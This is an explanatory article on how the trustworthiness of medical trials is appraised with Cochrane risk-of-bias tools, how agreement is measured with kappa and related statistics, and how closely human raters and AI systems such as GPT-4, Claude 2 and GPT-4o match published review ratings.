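# Can AI systems be trusted to judge the trustworthiness of evidence sources?

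## How evidence sources are appraised and how agreement is measured

Source appraisal means judging how far a study, document or news outlet deserves belief. It differs from summarising, because a person can accurately report what a study found without knowing whether the finding is right. Medicine has the most developed methods for appraisal because doctors and health agencies rely on systematic reviews, which find, appraise and combine all the research on one question by a stated method. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes such reviews, has its reviewers rate each included study's risk of bias, which is the chance that flaws in the study's design, conduct or reporting pushed its result away from the truth.

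Appraising a trial is slow. In early results that Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues report in *Reliability and applicability of the revised Cochrane 'Risk of bias' tool*, four raters with medium to high expertise took 34 minutes per trial on average. Researchers have tried for years to automate the appraisal, and they now mostly test large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Understanding those tests requires knowing what an assessor does with a trial and what the scores mean.

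### How an honest report can mislead

In an invented trial, a clinic enrols 200 patients to find out whether a new exercise programme relieves back pain better than usual care. Half have had pain for years and half for a few weeks. The programme has no effect, and three months later 80% of the long-standing cases and 30% of the recent ones are still in pain, whichever treatment they got.

Suppose a trial compares usual care with a back-pain programme that has no effect, and a computer produces a random list with 100 places in each group. If nobody at the clinic can see the list, each group ends up with roughly 50 long-standing and 50 recent cases, and 55 people in each group are still in pain at three months. But suppose the list is pinned up behind the reception desk, and the physiotherapist who enrols patients thinks the programme suits recent cases. When the next place is on the programme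 and the next patient has had a bad back for ten years, she suggests that he come back another day. By the end, the programme group has 30 long-standing and 70 recent cases, and the usual-care group has the reverse. Now 45 people in the programme group are still in pain, compared with 65 under usual care, so the programme appears to have spared 20 people in every 100.

A trial can use a truly random list and report accurate numbers but still lack allocation concealment, which means keeping the next assignment hidden until a patient has irrevocably joined the trial. The paper's authors may never learn of the failure. *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2019) describes several ways concealment fails: staff read a posted list, work out a rule such as alternation or date of birth, predict the last places in a block of fixed size,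 or hold translucent envelopes up to a bright light. Concealment is easy to confuse with blinding, which keeps people unaware of the treatment after assignment. Concealment is always possible, even in trials where blinding isn't, such as a comparison of surgery with no surgery.

Some real cases closely resemble the invented one. In a 1948 trial of anticoagulants after heart attacks, only patients admitted on odd dates got the drug. The drug group had 589 people and the other, admitted on even dates, had 442, which raised the suspicion that doctors had steered patients towards the new treatment.

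The average damage is smaller than these stories suggest. Higgins and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of studies that compared trials with and without particular flaws. Trials with inadequate or unclear concealment had effect estimates about 10% larger, mostly when the outcome was subjective, with no sign of a difference when the outcome was death. A trial with this flaw may still have got the right answer, but usually nobody can look up whether it did. Researchers testing an assessor, including an AI system, therefore nearly always use other people's judgements as the reference standard.

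### Rating a trial with RoB 2

Cochrane has recommended the RoB 2 tool for randomised trials since 2019. Cochrane calls it "results-based" because the assessor rates one result rather than the whole trial, so two results from the same paper, such as pain at three months and deaths at one year, can get different ratings. Before starting, the assessor chooses the result to rate and the effect of interest, which can be the effect of *assignment* (being offered the exercise programme, whether or not people turn up) or of *adhering* (actually doing it). The assessor also collects any available documents, such as the trial protocol and registry entry, because the journal article often leaves out details that matter for the rating.

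The assessment then runs through five domains, each a route by which bias can enter:

- the randomisation process;
- deviations from the intended interventions, for example when patients in the comparison group go and find the new treatment elsewhere;
- missing outcome data;
- measurement of the outcome;
- selection of the reported result, for example when investigators measured pain on three scales and published the most flattering.

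Within each domain, the assessor answers signalling questions that are meant to be reasonably factual, such as whether the allocation sequence was random and whether the people assessing the outcome were aware of the treatment. Assessing the effect of assignment involves 22 questions, though some apply only after certain answers to earlier ones. The possible answers are "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" and "no information", and "probably yes" counts the same as "yes" in the rating.

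The answer "no information" applies to fewer cases than its name suggests. If an experienced trials unit ran a large trial and the paper omits how the random sequence was generated, Higgins and colleagues advise answering "probably yes", because such a unit very likely did it properly. If the investigators used non-random sequences in other trials from the same period, "probably no" may be reasonable. An assessor therefore needs information that isn't in the paper.

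A fixed rule then turns the answers into a proposed rating of "low", "some concerns" or "high". In the randomisation domain, the rating is "high" if staff or patients could foresee the allocation, whatever the other answers. If there is no information about concealment, the rating is "high" when starting differences between the groups suggest a problem and "some concerns" when they do not. If concealment was adequate, the rating is "some concerns" when the sequence was not random or the starting differences suggest a problem, and "low" otherwise.

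A reviewer can now rate the back-pain trial for the effect of assignment. The paper mentions the posted list. It reports the patients' ages and sexes, which are well balanced between the groups, but not how long they had been in pain. It also does not report whether disappointed usual-care patients joined exercise classes on their own. The authors analysed all patients in the groups to which the list had assigned them, and all 200 returned the pain questionnaire. A protocol dated before recruitment specifies the questionnaire, time point and analysis that the trial used.

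| Domain | Answers that decide the rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | Sequence random: yes. Allocation concealed: no. | High |
| Deviations from intended interventions | Patients and staff knew the treatment: yes. Deviations caused by the trial setting: no information. Appropriate analysis: yes. | Some concerns |
| Missing outcome data | Data for all or nearly all patients: yes. | Low |
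| Measurement of the outcome | Same method in both groups: yes. Patients rated their own pain and knew their treatment: yes. Likely that this influenced their answers: probably no. | Some concerns |
| Selection of the reported result | Analysis followed a prior plan: yes. Result picked from several measurements or analyses: no. | Low |
| **Overall** | One domain at high risk | **High** |

The overall rating is at least as bad as the worst domain rating. It can be "high" even when no domain is rated worse than "some concerns", if several domains have that rating and the assessor thinks that together they substantially lower confidence in the result.

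The example is harder to rate if a telephone service at another hospital holds the list. The randomisation domain is then rated low risk, and the overall rating depends on whether knowing their treatment is *likely* to have influenced what patients wrote about their pain. Higgins and colleagues consider such influence likely when acupuncture is compared with no treatment. They also regard the risk as greater when the comparison is usual care than when it is another active treatment. Exercise against usual care is close to borderline. Two careful raters could disagree without either misreading the paper, one answering "probably no" and arriving at "some concerns" overall, the other answering "probably yes" and arriving at "high". The rater who answered "probably no" could still decide that two domains with "some concerns" justify "high".

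The missing-data domain was easy to judge here only because everyone replied. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, reject any fixed threshold for how much missing data is acceptable. In their example, 900 of 1,000 patients in a treatment group have known outcomes, and 18 of them (2%) died. If 20 of the other 100 also died, the true death rate would be 3.8%, nearly double the observed rate, even though only a tenth of the outcomes are missing. The assessor has to consider why outcomes are missing, and papers often do not explain this.

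RoB 2 is only partly mechanical. A spreadsheet could turn an assessor's answers into proposed ratings, but giving those answers takes judgement, as the pain question shows. So does the last step, because the tool's developers tell assessors to check each proposed rating and to override it, with written reasons, where they think it wrong. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test of AI models built around RoB 2, treats the tool as a deterministic set of rules that "eliminates subjective guesswork". That description fits only the step from answers to proposed ratings.

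### RoB 1, ROBINS-I and GRADE

RoB 1, the predecessor of RoB 2, appeared in 2008 and Cochrane updated it in 2011. It has no signalling questions and no explicit procedure for an overall rating. The assessor directly judges each domain as low, high or unclear risk and supports the judgement with evidence from the paper. According to Cochrane's *RoB 2* page, authors who update older reviews need not switch to the new tool, so RoB 1 ratings remain common. They are also convenient for testing AI, and five of the nine earlier datasets that Huang and colleagues list use RoB 1. A model's score on RoB 1 is weak evidence of how it would do on RoB 2, because the categories and the steps differ.

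Some methodologists prefer a simpler instrument to either. CLARITY's *Risk Of Bias instrument for Use in Systematic reviews-for Randomised Controlled Trials*, or ROBUST-RCT, has six core items. For each item, the assessor first establishes what happened in the trial, then judges the risk of bias.

ROBINS-I is for non-randomised studies of treatments, where patients or doctors chose the treatment. The main worry is confounding. Healthier people may have chosen the treatment, and their health rather than the treatment may explain the result. The tool dates from 2016. Cochrane's *Version 2 of the ROBINS-I tool to assess risk of bias* describes a revision that adds rules for turning answers into ratings, as in RoB 2. The developers announced a further draft on 30 November 2025 on their page, *Welcome to the website for the ROBINS-I tool*. Anyone comparing AI results on ROBINS-I should check which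 version the researchers used.

GRADE instead rates certainty in a whole body of evidence, such as all the trials of exercise for back pain. Risk of bias is one of several reasons to lower that certainty. *Core GRADE 4* (2025) sets out a version in which randomised trials start as high-certainty evidence and non-randomised studies as low. Users class each study as low or high risk of bias, then look at how much weight the high-risk studies carry and whether their results differ from the rest. One wrong rating therefore may or may not change the certainty that guideline writers attach to a treatment.

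### Reporting, bias and fabrication

A "trustworthy" label tends to conflate three separate questions: whether a study is well reported, whether it is biased and whether it is genuine.

Good reporting lets readers find out what the investigators did. *CONSORT 2025 Statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the standard checklist for reporting trials, which includes a discussion of limitations and sources of potential bias. Many papers fall short of such checklists. Higgins and colleagues cite a review in which only 45% of trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT, and 22% in other journals, adequately reported allocation concealment. They add that a missing description does not prove bad methods, since the journal may have had a tight word limit.

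The back-pain paper shows the reverse. It clearly reports a bad allocation method. If it had described patients only as "randomised", the assessor would have had to answer "no information" on concealment, and because ages and sexes were balanced, the domain would have been rated "some concerns". The paper gets a worse rating than that because it reports the method clearly. An assessor who takes thorough, fluent description as a sign of quality will therefore misjudge this kind of trial. A language model could plausibly make this mistake, since it has only the text to go on.

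Risk-of-bias tools mostly can't detect fabrication, because they are built on the assumption that the trial happened. The one limited exception in RoB 2 is that assessors may flag groups that are too similar at the start, since real randomisation leaves some chance differences. Higgins and colleagues cite John Carlisle, who examined baseline data from 5,087 trials and found more such similarity than chance would produce. It was also more common among trials that journals later retracted. Even so, if the paper describes sound methods, excessive similarity leads by default only to "some concerns". Someone who invents patients can just as easily invent sound methods, such as the use of a telephone randomisation service. A competent fake can therefore be rated "low" in all five domains, so checking for retractions and implausible data is a separate task.

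### Percent agreement, kappa, AC2, sensitivity and specificity

The reference standard is other people's ratings, so the result of a test is usually a measure of agreement. The simplest is percent agreement, the share of sources to which two assessors give the same rating. It can be misleading, because two assessors who rate nearly everything "low" will agree most of the time even if neither has read the sources.

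Kappa (κ) corrects for this. Call the observed agreement *p*ₒ and the agreement expected by chance *p*ₑ. Then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The chance figure comes from how often each rater uses each category. Suppose two raters assess 100 trials and each calls 90 of them low risk and 10 high. They agree on 84: 82 low and 2 high. If they had handed out their ratings at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on "low" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and on "high" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.82. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. Now suppose that each calls 50 trials low and 50 high, and they again agree on 84. Chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.34 / 0.50 = 0.68.

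| | Each rater calls 90 low, 10 high | Each rater calls 50 low, 50 high |
|---|---|---|
| Both say low | 82 | 42 |
| Both say high | 2 | 42 |
| They differ | 16 | 16 |
| Percent agreement | 84% | 84% |
| κ | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| AC2 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Sensitivity for high risk | 20% | 84% |
| Specificity | 91% | 84% |

On a widely used scale, kappa up to 0.20 is "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". The same 84 agreements therefore count as slight in one sample and substantial in the other. Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025), who tested Anthropic's Claude 2 in February 2024, warn in *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* that kappa can mislead when the categories are this unbalanced. They also calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient as a check, but it would not have helped in the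 lopsided example above, where it is also 0.11.

The kappa of 0.11 still reflects real disagreement if the point of appraisal is to catch bad trials. Of the 18 trials that at least one rater called high risk, both raters called only 2 high risk. However, this kappa is not comparable with one from a sample where high-risk trials were common.

Gwet's AC2 estimates chance agreement differently, and its estimate shrinks as ratings become more concentrated in one category. With two categories, and with *π* as the average share of "low" ratings, chance agreement is 2*π*(1 − *π*). For the lopsided sample, that is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and AC2 is (0.84 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), about 0.80. Like weighted kappa, which Eisele-Metzger and colleagues used, AC2 also allows partial credit for near misses, so "low" against "some concerns" counts as a smaller disagreement than "low" against "high". When more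 than two people rate the same trials, researchers can use Fleiss' kappa, as Minozzi and colleagues did.

To calculate sensitivity and specificity, researchers have to treat one set of ratings as the reference standard. Sensitivity for high risk is the share of sources rated high by the reference that the assessor also rates high. Specificity is the share of the remaining sources that the assessor also rates below high. RoB 2 has three ratings, so researchers first have to merge two of them. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues compared "high" with "some concerns" and "low" combined, and separately compared "low" with the other two combined. In the lopsided sample, if one rater is the reference, the other identifies 2 of the 10 high-risk trials, a sensitivity of 20%, even though the two raters agree on 84% of trials.

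These measures can differ widely for the same assessor. Suppose an assessor rates all 100 trials "low" when the reference rates 90 low and 10 high. Percent agreement is 90%, specificity is 100% and AC2 is 0.89, which all look excellent. But kappa and sensitivity are both 0, because the assessor identified none of the 10 high trials. If a test reports only the first three figures, readers cannot tell this assessor from a good one.

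It also matters whether a rating is lenient, putting the risk of bias lower than the reference does, or severe, putting it higher. Percent agreement, kappa and AC2 don't distinguish between these errors, so two AI models with the same kappa could err in opposite directions, one rating flawed trials as sound and the other rating sound trials as flawed. Telling them apart requires the full table of ratings, or at least both sensitivity and specificity. Even then, an assessor with 20% sensitivity has missed 80% of flawed trials only if the reference rated those trials correctly.

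## Studies of how far human assessors agree

When an AI system and a human reference standard disagree about a trial, the human rating may be the wrong one. How often to suspect this depends partly on how well people using the same tool agree with each other.

*The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2020) provides the main evidence on agreement between RoB 2 assessors. Four experienced raters independently used the tool to assess one outcome from each of 70 randomly chosen trials. They agreed beforehand which outcome to rate and whether to assess the effect of being assigned to the intervention or of adhering to it. This removed two possible sources of disagreement, but the raters did not practise together on shared examples. Fleiss' kappa for the overall rating was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24).

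Practice alone does not seem to have improved agreement. Minozzi and colleagues had reported a kappa of 0.27 for the first 30 trials. The average time per trial fell from 34 minutes at that stage to 28 across all 70, which implies an average of roughly 24 minutes for the last 40. The raters got faster and, if anything, agreed less, although the later trials may have been harder.

### Agreement within and between teams

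Systematic reviewers normally rate trials in pairs and publish only the consensus they reach through discussion, which should remove individual errors. To test whether it does, Hartling, Hamm and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the Risk of Bias tool showed low reliability between individual reviewers*, had pairs of reviewers at four centres reach consensus RoB 1 ratings on the same 30 trials. Kappa between the centres was 0.60 for sequence generation (whether the order of assignment was random), 0.37 for allocation concealment, and between 0.05 and 0.09 for blinding, missing data and selective reporting. Individual reviewers in a larger sample from the same project had reached at least 0.24 on every domain, so discussion within a pair evidently does not bring its ratings closer to those of pairs at other centres.

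Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues (2014), in *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, tested Cochrane's published ratings of 109 physical therapy trials from 17 Cochrane reviews. Pairs drawn from a panel of six reviewers rated the trials again with RoB 1, without seeing Cochrane's ratings. Kappa for the overall rating was 0.55 within the panel and 0.02 between the panel's consensus and Cochrane's ratings.

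Much of that gap comes from the choice between "high" and "unclear". Cochrane's reviewers rated 66 trials "high" and 33 "unclear", while the panel rated 31 "high" and 74 "unclear". In 45 trials, Cochrane's reviewers chose "high" and the panel chose "unclear". If the two groups had shared a standard and differed only through random slips, they would have used each rating about as often as each other, so they were probably applying different standards. They may also have been rating different outcomes, since 12 of the 17 reviews did not clearly specify which outcome their ratings referred to. The outcome can affect the rating because a lack of blinding can matter a lot for pain and hardly at all for a blood test.

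The disagreement also affected whole meta-analyses, which combine trial results. In 10 of the 17, Cochrane's ratings put most of the evidence at high risk of bias, while the panel's put most of it at unclear risk. In a meta-analysis of exercise for hip osteoarthritis, most of the evidence was at low risk according to Cochrane and high risk according to the panel.

Many studies appear in more than one review, so researchers can also compare existing ratings without recruiting new raters. *Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomized controlled trials* (Yao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compares ratings of 78 trials that at least two Cochrane reviews on high blood pressure had assessed with RoB 1. The overall ratings matched for 44 trials (56%). *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools* (Saadi, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison for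 171 non-randomised studies assessed with ROBINS-I. Different reviews gave the same overall rating 63% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40 and a Gwet coefficient of 0.53. These comparisons show how teams rate studies outside a test, but the teams may have worked from different documents.

### Which judgements people agree on

| RoB 1 domain | Within the panel of Armijo-Olivo and colleagues (κ) | Panel against Cochrane (κ) | Between Cochrane reviews in Yao and colleagues (% agreement) |
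|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | 0.71 | 0.62 | 24% |
| Allocation concealment | 0.79 | 0.30 | 24% |
| Blinding of participants and staff | 0.56 | 0.15 | 47% |
| Blinding of outcome assessors | 0.54 | 0.41 | 95% |
| Missing outcome data | 0.71 | 0.24 | 75% |
| Selective reporting | 0.50 | 0.13 | 79% |
| Other bias | 0.32 | −0.04 | 76% |
| **Overall** | 0.55 | 0.02 | 56% |

Sequence generation is usually among the domains assessors agree on most, presumably because a paper either describes a random method or doesn't. In the 2020 test of RoB 2, agreement was also highest for the randomisation domain, with a kappa of 0.45. It was lowest for deviations from the intended interventions, with a kappa of 0.04 for trials rated on the effect of assignment. Agreement with Cochrane on "other bias" was poor partly because that domain has no fixed content.

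The blood pressure reviews nearly reverse this order. Percentages and kappas are not comparable, but the reviews agreed on sequence generation in only 12 of 51 trials, which is strikingly low. In 30 of the other 39, the ratings were split between "unclear" and "high". An example that Yao and colleagues quote suggests why. Some of the studies gave everyone a cholesterol drug and had no placebo group. One review rated sequence generation "high" because the study only compared patients before and after treatment. Another rated it "unclear" because the question did not apply. If two reviews shared many such studies, one difference of convention would produce a disagreement on each of them. Yao and colleagues also cite a larger comparison of 1,604 trials that were in more than one Cochrane review, where agreement was 81% on sequence generation and 57% on missing data.

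Agreement on the blinding of outcome assessors also depends heavily on the topic. It was 95% in the blood pressure reviews, which used objective outcomes, but only 35% in a similar study of fertility reviews that Yao and colleagues cite. It therefore makes little sense to quote one reliability figure for a tool without naming the topic and the raters.

### Why assessors disagree

Raters may agree less when papers are vague. *Reliability of the PEDro scale* (Paci, Bianchini and Baccini, 2022) compared physiotherapy trials from ordinary journals with trials from "predatory" journals, those suspected of taking authors' fees without properly checking the articles. Two raters scored each of 298 trials on the PEDro scale, a ten-point checklist of trial quality. Agreement (kappa) on whether a trial passed the usual quality threshold was 0.57 for the ordinary journals and 0.28 for the predatory ones.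 The gap was largest on whether the trial groups were similar at the start (0.62 against 0.19). Poor reporting is a likely explanation, though Paci and colleagues did not measure it directly. Scores in the predatory journals also varied less, which tends to lower agreement statistics.

Assessors can disagree even when a trial is clearly reported. In *Validity and Inter-Rater Reliability Testing of Quality Assessment Instruments*, the full report of the four-centre project, Hartling, Hamm and Milne (2012) reviewed the disagreements and found that, for most domains, the reviewers had found the same information but judged it differently. In one trial, patients and staff knew the treatment but the person assessing the outcome did not. All four pairs noted this, but two rated blinding "low", one "unclear" and one "high".

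Yao and colleagues reached a different conclusion using the explanations that Cochrane reviewers write beside their ratings. Across all seven domains, they attributed 100 of 183 disagreements to reviewers extracting different information, 51 to reviewers judging the same information differently, and the rest to incomplete descriptions. Their first category seems too broad, because it includes the cholesterol-drug example, where both reviews had noticed the missing comparison group but chose different labels for it. In one clear example of the second category, two reviews quoted the same sentence, which said that patients were "placed at random" into well-matched groups, and both noted that the paper did not describe the method. One review rated sequence generation "low" because the groups matched, while the other rated it "unclear".

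ROBUST-RCT might help to distinguish these causes because it has separate steps for facts and judgement. In the second step of its blinding item, raters judge how likely a lack of blinding is to have influenced the outcome (Sterne, 2025, *Assessing risk of bias in randomized trials*). If two raters differ, their answers to the first step show whether they disagree about the facts.

Individual teams are fairly consistent within their own reviews. *Assessments of attrition bias in Cochrane systematic reviews are highly inconsistent* examines ratings for missing data in 729 Cochrane reviews. Only 34 of those reviews gave different ratings for the same written explanation, such as calling "no missing data" low risk in one trial and unclear in another. Most of the inconsistency is between reviews, which suggests that it comes more from teams following different rules than from individual carelessness.

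Some disagreement comes from assessors misusing the tools. D'Souza, Macdowall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2*, cite a study of 267 non-Cochrane reviews, 82% of which wrongly applied RoB 2 to whole trials instead of particular results. In another set of 208 reviews, some authors who said they had used RoB 2 had used RoB 1.

The rule for the overall rating then magnifies small differences. In the study by Armijo-Olivo and colleagues, one "high" among seven items made the whole trial "high". Suppose a trial deserves no "high" ratings, and two raters each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly giving one on any item. They will agree on each item about 90% of the time. But each has a 30% chance of giving at least one mistaken "high" (1 − 0.95⁷), so they will agree on whether the trial is "high" overall only 58% of the time. The same rule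 can hide disagreement. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, papers reported so little about adherence that both the human reviewers and Cochrane rated all 20 trials assessed for that effect "high" overall.

### What training and written instructions change

Raters can try to improve agreement by writing down how they will handle hard cases. *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this approach during a Cochrane review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. Four raters first applied RoB 2 to five trials. Kappa for the overall rating was −0.15, slightly worse than chance, and each trial took nearly three hours. The raters then discussed their differences and wrote instructions for answering the signalling questions in that review,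 which took about 40 hours including the calibration exercise. Afterwards, kappa was 0.42 on the remaining 11 trials, and the average time per trial fell to 41 minutes.

The rise in kappa from −0.15 to 0.42 overstates what the study shows, because the two figures come from different sets of trials. On the original five trials, kappa after the instructions was only 0.11, even though the raters had already discussed them. Five trials are too few to estimate kappa precisely, and without a comparison group, the study cannot separate the effect of the instructions from that of knowing the subject better. Still, 0.42 is well above the kappa of 0.16 in the 2020 study, which had no calibration exercise.

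da Costa, Beckett and colleagues, in *Effect of standardized training*, did include a comparison group in their 2017 experiment with RoB 1. They randomly assigned four doctoral students with no experience of the task to minimal or intensive training. Both pairs heard a one-hour lecture. The intensive pair also got detailed rules and practised on ten articles, with feedback from an experienced rater, over about eight hours in all. Each student then rated 56 trials of physical therapy for knee osteoarthritis. The reference standard was the consensus of two experienced raters who followed the same detailed rules.

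| Domain | Minimal training: κ with each other | Minimal training: κ with reference | Intensive training: κ with each other | Intensive training: κ with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Allocation concealment | 0.38 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Blinding of patients | 0.30 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Blinding of therapists | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
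| Blinding of outcome assessors | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Missing outcome data | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

After intensive training, two novices made almost the same judgements as each other. Their agreement with the reference improved less, and the improvement was statistically clear only for allocation concealment and missing data. With two people in each group, some of the difference may also come from the students themselves rather than the training. All four correctly guessed which training they had received, so the minimally trained pair may have become discouraged.

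On blinding of outcome assessors, the intensively trained students agreed with each other on every trial (kappa 1.00), but their kappa with the experienced raters was only 0.41. The students shared an interpretation of the rules that differed from that of the experienced raters, who had helped to write them. A researcher who saw only the students' agreement with each other would have thought this was their best domain.

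Written rules also contain choices that another competent team might not make. Armijo-Olivo and colleagues' panel rated concealment "low" only if a trial used central allocation or envelopes that were numbered, opaque and sealed. That probably helps explain why agreement on this domain was 0.79 within the panel but only 0.30 between the panel and Cochrane. D'Souza and colleagues published several of the rules they used in a review of remote therapy for alcohol and drug problems. They assumed that people who dropped out had probably relapsed, so trials that counted every missing participant as a relapse could get a "low" rating for missing data. Trials that used multiple imputation, which estimates missing outcomes from the observed ones, could only get "high". The reasoning is sensible for addiction, and they say that it depends on the context. A team that did not share the assumption could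 reverse those ratings and apply its rules just as consistently.

### Whether low agreement means that ratings are wrong

Hartling and colleagues argue in their 2012 report that low agreement casts doubt on the ratings' validity, because a measure must be reliable to be valid. This is broadly right for a single rater. In classical test theory, which treats each score as the truth plus random error, a score's correlation with the truth can't exceed the square root of its reliability. Kappa only roughly approximates reliability in this sense, but a kappa of 0.16 would limit that correlation to about 0.4.

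The argument is weaker for low kappas in general, because some of them come from samples in which nearly every trial gets the same rating. In Paci and colleagues' study, the raters agreed on 95% of trials for the PEDro item on random allocation, but kappa was only 0.01 because nearly every trial passed. That low kappa isn't evidence that the raters were wrong about the trials.

It is weaker again for ratings that combine several people's judgements, because independent errors partly cancel. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability

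*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0.16, pooling ratings gives a reliability of 0.43 with four raters and 0.66 with ten. Discussion can have a similar effect. When the minimally trained students rated blinding of patients, their individual ratings had a kappa of 0.30 with each other, but their consensus had a kappa of 0.81 with the experts' reference rating.

Averaging ratings cancels only errors that differ from person to person. If ten raters all take the phrase "double-blind" as proof of low risk, their average contains the same mistake and their kappa is still high. Adding raters does not remove a shared error, and training can create one by teaching everyone the same questionable rule. Comparing teams that trained separately can reveal such an error, as it did with Cochrane's reviewers and the outside panel. With a kappa near zero and neither group giving almost everything the same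 rating, at least one set of ratings must be a poor guide to the truth, but the comparison doesn't identify which.

Hartling and colleagues looked for evidence outside the ratings by checking whether trials with worse ratings reported different treatment effects, as they might if bias had inflated their results. They found no statistically significant difference in any domain or overall. But the test was weak, because the reviewers had rated only one of the 154 trials "low" overall, which left almost nothing to compare the others with. Bias can also push results in either direction, so its effects may have cancelled out across such a mixed group of trials.

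## AI ratings compared with ratings published in reviews

The easiest way to test an AI system's appraisal is to have it rate trials that reviewers have already rated and count how often the ratings match. The published ratings serve as the reference standard, so researchers don't have to recruit raters. Cochrane reviews are especially convenient because they include an explanation for each rating, so anyone can see what a disagreement was about.

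### RobotReviewer

Cochrane's ratings were also used to develop automated systems before large language models. RobotReviewer, a machine-learning system presented in 2015 and 2016, learned from Cochrane's database of reviews, according to *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature*. *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* reports that the training data were a large sample of these ratings and the passages reviewers had quoted to support them. For each domain in a new report, RobotReviewer calculates a probability and gives a rating of "low" if it is below 0.5 or "high or unclear" if it is above 0.5. It also displays the passages that support the rating.

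*Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* explains why RobotReviewer covers only four of RoB 1's seven domains: sequence generation, allocation concealment and the two kinds of blinding. An assessor can judge these from the paper alone, without the calculations that missing data require. The developers merged "high" with "unclear" partly to simplify the model and partly because reviewers often group the ratings that way, for instance when they repeat an analysis with only the low-risk trials. As a result, RobotReviewer cannot distinguish a trial with a known flaw from one with a vague description. Cochrane's reviewers and the outside panel of Armijo-Olivo and colleagues disagreed most on this distinction.

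RobotReviewer's ratings matched human ratings 65% of the time on average (range 39% to 91%), while human raters matched each other 79% of the time. RobotReviewer learned to predict Cochrane's ratings, so high agreement would show only that it reproduces them, including any mistakes that Cochrane reviewers tend to share. Large language models have no specific training on risk of bias. Researchers instead give them written instructions, called a prompt, along with the trial report.

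### How often the ratings match

Pitre and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in September and October 2023, using OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate 157 trials from 34 Cochrane reviews with RoB 2. Kappa for agreement with the reviews' overall ratings was 0.16. It stayed between 0.11 and 0.17 across three prompts, which ranged from minimal to very detailed.

One example shows a typical difficulty. According to one trial report, staff had assigned patients through an "interactive web-response system". An experienced reviewer would take this to mean that a central computer kept the next assignment hidden. GPT-4 rated the randomization domain "some concerns" because the report did not explicitly mention concealment. It was right about the report, but assessors using RoB 2 are supposed to draw on what they know about how trials work.

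Eisele-Metzger and colleagues developed their prompt more carefully. They piloted various prompts on 30 trials, then tested Claude 2 on 100 others drawn at random from 78 Cochrane reviews. Claude 2 received separate instructions for each of the five domains, then a sixth prompt asking for an overall rating based on its five answers. They ran everything three times and used the most frequent answer. The overall rating matched Cochrane's in 41 of the 100 trials, with a kappa of 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.38). Kappa was 0.28 when they asked the model to reason step by step and 0.19 when they used a much shorter prompt.

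*Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* (Taneri, 2025) found higher agreement. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in January 2025 with prompts based on RoB 2's signalling questions. On 84 trials from eight Cochrane reviews, 59% of GPT-4o's overall ratings matched the published ones, with a kappa of 0.51. However, 60 of the 84 trials came from a single review of exercise for Parkinson's disease, so the result mostly shows how well GPT-4o matched one team on one topic.

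In *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025) took one trial from each of 75 Cochrane reviews that had used RoB 1. GPT-4o, tested in February 2025, matched 51% of the reviews' overall ratings, with a kappa of 0.22.

*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests. OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek v3, xAI's Grok 3 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 assessed 200 trials between March and May 2025. Half the trials came from Cochrane reviews that used RoB 1, and kappa for these ranged from 0.27 to 0.39. The other half came from six meta-analyses in leading medical journals that used RoB 2, and kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.13. The two halves also covered different topics and had different reviewers, so the gap cannot be attributed to the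 RoB version alone.

These kappas are not fully comparable because the studies calculated them differently. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues used weighted kappa, as did Taneri, and both counted a one-step difference as only a quarter as serious as a two-step one. Nyrhi and colleagues counted all disagreements equally. The published tables of ratings make it possible to recalculate the first two results without weighting.

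| Test | Model and test date | Trials | Reported κ | κ without partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitre and colleagues | GPT-4, September to October 2023 | 157, RoB 2 | 0.16 | not reported |
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | Claude 2, February 2024 | 100, RoB 2 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Taneri | GPT-4o, January 2025 | 84, RoB 2 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Rose and colleagues | GPT-4o, February 2025 | 75, RoB 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
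| Nyrhi and colleagues | Four models, March to May 2025 | 100, RoB 2 | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.06 to 0.13 |

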